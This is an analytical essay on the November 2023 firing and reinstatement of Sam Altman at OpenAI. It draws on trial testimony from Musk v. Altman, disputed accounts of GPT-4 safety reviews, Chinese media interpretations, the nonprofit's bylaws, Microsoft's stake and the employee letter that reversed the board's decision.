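*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, describes two cases. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

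The complaint about ChatGPT was that the board had not been told about the launch. Toner and McCauley testified that they discovered it through screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised, since she was "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought it showed that OpenAI's processes for decisions affecting the mission were inadequate. Altman answered that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been talking about a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

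The most serious allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, the model from OpenAI's November 2023 developer conference. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. When lawyers asked Murati whether he had been telling the truth, she said "No." *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing *The New Yorker*, and names Jason Kwon as the head of the legal department.

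世昕 had also traced the firing to that conference, but blamed Altman's commercial plans. According to the sworn evidence, the problem with GPT-4 Turbo was what Altman allegedly said about its review.

Whether GPT-4 Turbo was released without a safety review is disputed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it was, but TokenFeed, a much weaker source than the court reporters, says that Murati made sure it went through the safety board anyway. Sutskever had given the episode its own section in his document, yet he testified that he had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or even whether Altman had wanted it to be. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

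Dishonesty seems to have mattered more than safety in the directors' decision to fire Altman. Judging by Toner's list, he would probably have kept his job if he had sold products just as quickly but told the board exactly what each safety committee had approved. If he had lied only about revenue, the directors would still have had grounds to fire him, though perhaps less urgency.

But a part-time board can't test models itself. It relies on the people who built a model, and above all on the chief executive, to tell it whether the model is safe, so a false report about a safety review leaves it unable to oversee safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, made a similar argument to the jury. He said that, assuming Molo's version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned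 out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. McCauley also said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

Murati's testimony shows that people can classify the same facts differently. She supplied the story about the skipped review, which is as close to a safety complaint as anything in the case, but she said her problem with Altman was not about safety.

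### Altman's answer and the unpublished review

Altman denied the central charge, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He spoke of "misunderstandings", criticised how the directors had handled his removal and called the affair an "incredible betrayal". When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (OPB, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who has criticised some of the company's legal tactics, has written that history will show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone".

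Sutskever's evidence was weak, which helps Altman's case. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. Sutskever suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but didn't know whether anyone had followed up, and he hadn't spoken to any of the people OpenAI's lawyer asked him about. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. One of the supposed lies was that Altman had told him and a colleague "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". That may have been deceit, or Altman may just have hated disappointing people.

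The witnesses had interests too. Murati now runs a competing company. Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to go easy on the company, but he repeated his accusations against its chief executive.

A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the investigation that Altman had accepted. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the lawyers had concluded his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the old board had acted because of a loss of trust, not over safety. This counts against the two-camp explanation and matches what Toner and McCauley later said under oath. The review leaves open whether Altman lied. "Did not mandate removal" means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him, so they may still have had good reason to.

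OpenAI published no report, so outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers examined or what they concluded about the safety reviews. *The New Yorker* found no written report at all. Altman recalled that new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Altman, who was under investigation, had himself proposed the committee's two members, Taylor and Summers, as directors in messages to Microsoft on the day of the settlement. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but was too removed from the process to judge the inquiry.

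### Two Chinese readings of the court record

Fortune (2025) observed that by 2025 the public explanation had shifted from AI safety to the executives' doubts about Altman. Chinese outlets also followed the lawsuit, and two used its documents to reject the safety explanation in opposite ways.

In February 2026 New Intelligence (新智元), a Chinese outlet that covers AI, attributed the firing to jealousy. It said Sutskever could not bear the rise of Jakub Pachocki, the researcher who resigned in support of Altman on the first night. It based this on an email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to Nadella. This is the most complete palace intrigue in any of the later accounts, with Altman as a ruler who prefers a new favourite, Pachocki, to an old one, Sutskever.

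The email is genuine. Internal Tech Emails published it that month as a document from Musk's case, under the heading "Why the OpenAI board really fired Sam Altman". Scott sent it at 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November 2023, less than two days after the firing, to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, who needed a timeline. Nadella and three others also received it. Scott offered "our best understanding of what was going on". He thought Sutskever and Altman had been increasingly falling out "over a variety of issues".

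Scott gave only his "best understanding" and cited "a variety of issues", which is a weaker claim than that the firing was "really" about one man's jealousy. He was also badly placed to know. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and the directors had not consulted it. Murati called Scott and Nadella only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news, and she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck", Scott wrote. She had learned of the decision the night before. Nobody outside a small circle had seen Sutskever's document. Microsoft also had an interest in how the firing was explained. By Saturday evening it had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary in case it needed to take in Altman and his staff, and a quarrel between a scientist and his boss was a more convenient story for a prospective employer than a board that had stopped believing Altman.

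In one section of his 52 pages of evidence, Sutskever himself accuses Altman of "pitting Jakub [Pachocki] against Ilya", and Pachocki allegedly heard a different account of how the company would be run. Altman reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. So there probably was some rivalry, and Sutskever is a poor witness to whether he was jealous. But he had been thinking about Altman's removal since at least the autumn of 2022, well before that demotion. Jealousy also explains only one of the four votes, since D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were not competing with Pachocki.

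TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology site, drew a different lesson from Sutskever's deposition in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*: "The crisis wasn't ideology. It was governance failure." In its account, the board could not do its job because it could no longer trust its chief executive on important matters. The article misquotes Sutskever's "consistent pattern of lying" as a "persistent" one and implies that he wrote the 52 pages for the lawsuit, when he had written them for the directors in 2023. But its explanation is much closer than New Intelligence's to Toner and McCauley's sworn testimony, and it accounts for all four votes.

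TMTPost separates governance from safety too sharply when it calls the crisis a breakdown of trust and "not a debate about alignment trajectories" (alignment means keeping AI in line with human aims). When Toner checked how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had really approved, she was dealing with both governance and safety.

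## Why the board had the power to fire Altman and still lost

OpenAI's company documents gave the four directors who dismissed Altman the legal power to do so, whereas power in a palace drama comes from the emperor's favour. The directors still lost within five days to employees and investors who had no vote. 世昕 saw that a story about courtiers could not explain this, and wrote that OpenAI's unusual organisation, in which only "all the employees" could really check the board, had largely made the 宫斗 (palace intrigue) possible.

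### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit registered in Delaware, was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing. The nonprofit also owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the subsidiary. As Parr explains in *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*, the nonprofit owned a holding company that owned most of the for-profit business, and Microsoft owned part of the rest. Because ownership was separate from management, an investor could buy a large share of the business without gaining any say over who ran it.

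OpenAI (2019) also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements, which opened with a large purple warning box, accepting that OpenAI's mission came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

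Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors who damaged their investment. The directors' duty was to the mission of building artificial general intelligence that benefits humanity. Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with that mission was therefore a defensible reading of a director's job, however badly the staff took it.

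The nonprofit's bylaws protected the directors further. In the version filed with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, the directors were the nonprofit's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director. They could do so at any time, with or without cause. A majority could also act without a meeting by signing a written consent, and did not have to warn the others. A special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message. Altman had less than a day's notice of Friday's call and Brockman had none, so if these rules still applied, the four directors probably relied on written consent.

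The rules had changed somewhat by then, since the 2017 bylaws allowed at most seven directors and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019. But the majority rule seems to have stayed in place. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce news site's summary of an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness.

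### Four votes out of six

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board in 2023, which reduced it from nine members to six and the majority from five votes to four. Sutskever had been waiting for a board less friendly to Altman, and to fire Altman he now needed only the three independent directors to vote with him.

Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, and none is known to have voted against. The other two had no chance to vote: Altman was not given a vote, according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, and Brockman was not at the meeting, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), by the law professors Fan and Nguyen. 世昕's count of 4:2 wrongly implies that both men voted against the removal, but four was a majority of six either way.

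Removing Brockman from the board was harsh but useful. With him and Altman gone, the four directors who had agreed to fire Altman were the entire board, and only they could choose his successor.

### What Microsoft had bought

世昕 called Microsoft OpenAI's largest shareholder. 蔡 and colleagues gave it 49 per cent of the shares, although they also quoted OpenAI's own statement that Microsoft had no board seat and no control. Microsoft was certainly the largest investor, having put in or promised about $13 billion by 2023. What it had received in return was unusual:

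| Area | What Microsoft had in November 2023 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers | A director or an observer |
| Votes | Vetoes of the kind that protect an investor's money | A formal say in strategy or in who ran OpenAI |
| Profits | Up to half of OpenAI's returns until it had recovered part of its investment | Any returns above its cap |
| Technology | An exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property | Rights to artificial general intelligence |
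| Computing | The exclusive contract to supply it | The right to decide which models OpenAI built |

The 49 per cent figure probably comes from the share of profits, which Fan and Nguyen contrast with traditional equity. Microsoft did later acquire ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent after an October 2025 reorganisation, slightly more than the nonprofit's 26 per cent, but the nonprofit still appoints the directors.

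Much of the table comes from *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. The authority opened its investigation two weeks after Altman's return because it suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI the week he returned. The board's decision had nothing to do with Microsoft, and the authority concluded from both companies' internal documents that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

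Earlier agreements had given Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but Microsoft never used it, and the 2023 agreement left it out. A Microsoft director might not have saved Altman, because the four directors who voted to fire him would still have been a majority on a board of seven.

The regulator's findings also make it harder to see Nadella as a mediator. After the firing, Microsoft had little communication with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and OpenAI's managers. It sided with Altman, and the regulator thought he might not have got his job back without Microsoft.

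Microsoft may have had more influence over the new board than the regulator's account suggests. The regulator found that Microsoft was consulted only indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was "not decisive". But Nadella later testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella called their input suggestions, but it must have been hard to ignore because Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's computing.

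### How the directors lost the company

The directors did not have to explain why they dismissed Altman, but they could not make people work for the company without an explanation. On Monday 20 November, Fortune (2023) reported that their reason was still unverified. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, and called the directors' conduct "amateur city". Sutskever, who had given them 52 pages of accusations, partly blamed "legal advice that wasn't very good".

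The silence came when employees stood to lose money. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Because OpenAI was not publicly traded, the sale was a rare chance for employees to sell their stakes for cash. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and later that it would go ahead after his return.

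Shortly before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman would join Microsoft, and in Monday's letter the employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They could therefore threaten to leave without risking unemployment. If they had left, the directors would have kept their legal authority over a company with almost no staff, while its largest investor employed the people who knew how to build its models. In *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, said the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter".

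The employees who signed the letter told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They demanded two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and former director Will Hurd. Only Taylor joined the new board. The employees won by making the board's power useless, but the settlement still needed the directors' agreement because only they could legally remove board members or elect successors.

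### Why 745 people signed

Reports of the letter gave different totals because people kept signing it. 世昕 reported 650 signatures out of 770 employees, about 84 per cent, on Monday morning, California time. By that evening, Confino reported more than 700 out of roughly 750. Fan and Nguyen's "nearly 670" out of 700 looks like another count from that Monday. The final figure was 745 out of about 770. Estimates of OpenAI's workforce also varied, so the percentages are harder to compare than the signature counts.

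The signatures alone don't establish why employees signed. Many employees were plainly loyal to Altman, and hundreds of them had money at stake, two motives that 世昕 mentioned. Fan and Nguyen attribute the backlash to fear of corporate instability, though they cite no survey of the people who signed. These motives are hard to separate because a collapse would have destroyed both the employees' work and the value of their shares. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

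Some employees probably also signed because so many others had. The first signatories were taking a position against their employer, but someone who hesitated until 700 colleagues had signed was deciding whether to stay behind if nearly everyone else left, and might have signed even with no opinion of Altman.

Sutskever is the signatory whose reasons are best documented. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that he testified in May 2026 that he had deliberately stayed off the internet the weekend after the vote and at first did not know about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he supported Altman's return after Microsoft had offered everyone jobs and most of the staff had threatened to take them. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company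 would be destroyed," he told the court. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* quotes his testimony calling the reversal a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw.

This explanation fits the order of events, though it is also convenient for Sutskever, whose shares in the rescued company are now worth billions. He need not have changed his mind about Altman, and he still defended the firing when he testified. But by Monday the likely consequences had grown worse, and he was less willing to accept them than Toner was.

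### People who do not fit the camps

Murati changed sides at least as sharply as Sutskever. Sutskever testified that the two had talked about Altman's leadership "for a long time" and had discussed removing him. She supplied complaints for Sutskever's document, accepted Altman's job when the board offered it, and within two days was trying to bring Altman back. She was also one of the letter's lead signatories. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she testified Altman had "undermined" her. Confino, citing Bloomberg, wrote that she wanted to rehire Altman and Brockman "in different roles", so she may at first have wanted a compromise rather than a full restoration.

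Mira Murati may have thought both that Altman was a bad manager and that OpenAI would fall apart without him. Those beliefs are compatible, and as interim chief executive she was responsible for keeping the company together. This explanation is simpler than the palace-drama version, in which she is a schemer who misjudged which side would win.

D'Angelo voted to remove Altman, did not join the revolt, and kept his board seat. He is still listed as a director of OpenAI's nonprofit and took a place on its safety committee. Critics pointed out that he ran Poe, a chatbot platform that they saw as a competitor of OpenAI, though he has described it as more of a collaborator. A returning hero in a palace drama would hardly leave such a man in office. His survival makes more sense as part of a settlement in which Altman's side got a new majority and D'Angelo stayed to see that the promised investigation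 took place.

### Where the court plot fits

Some of the week did resemble a palace drama. Sutskever collected his evidence in secret, and the directors surprised even their chairman. Altman's side also organised privately. *The New Yorker* reported that Altman gathered advisers at his San Francisco home to plan his return, including the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who sent a journalist damaging information about the board.

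Altman's opponents also left, but not all at once. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats in the settlement, but Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 and later founded Safe Superintelligence, a rival AI company. Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer and announced her departure in September 2024, ten months after the firing. Some of these departures may have been slow revenge, but people also leave companies after bitter disputes without being forced out.

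Altman's legal position also became stronger. According to Schizer's analysis, firing him has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors since October 2025. Four votes out of six would just meet that threshold if all six directors were non-employees, but Sutskever's vote in 2023 would not have counted because he worked for OpenAI. The nonprofit can still replace the for-profit's directors at any time, so a determined majority of its board could remove Altman that way.
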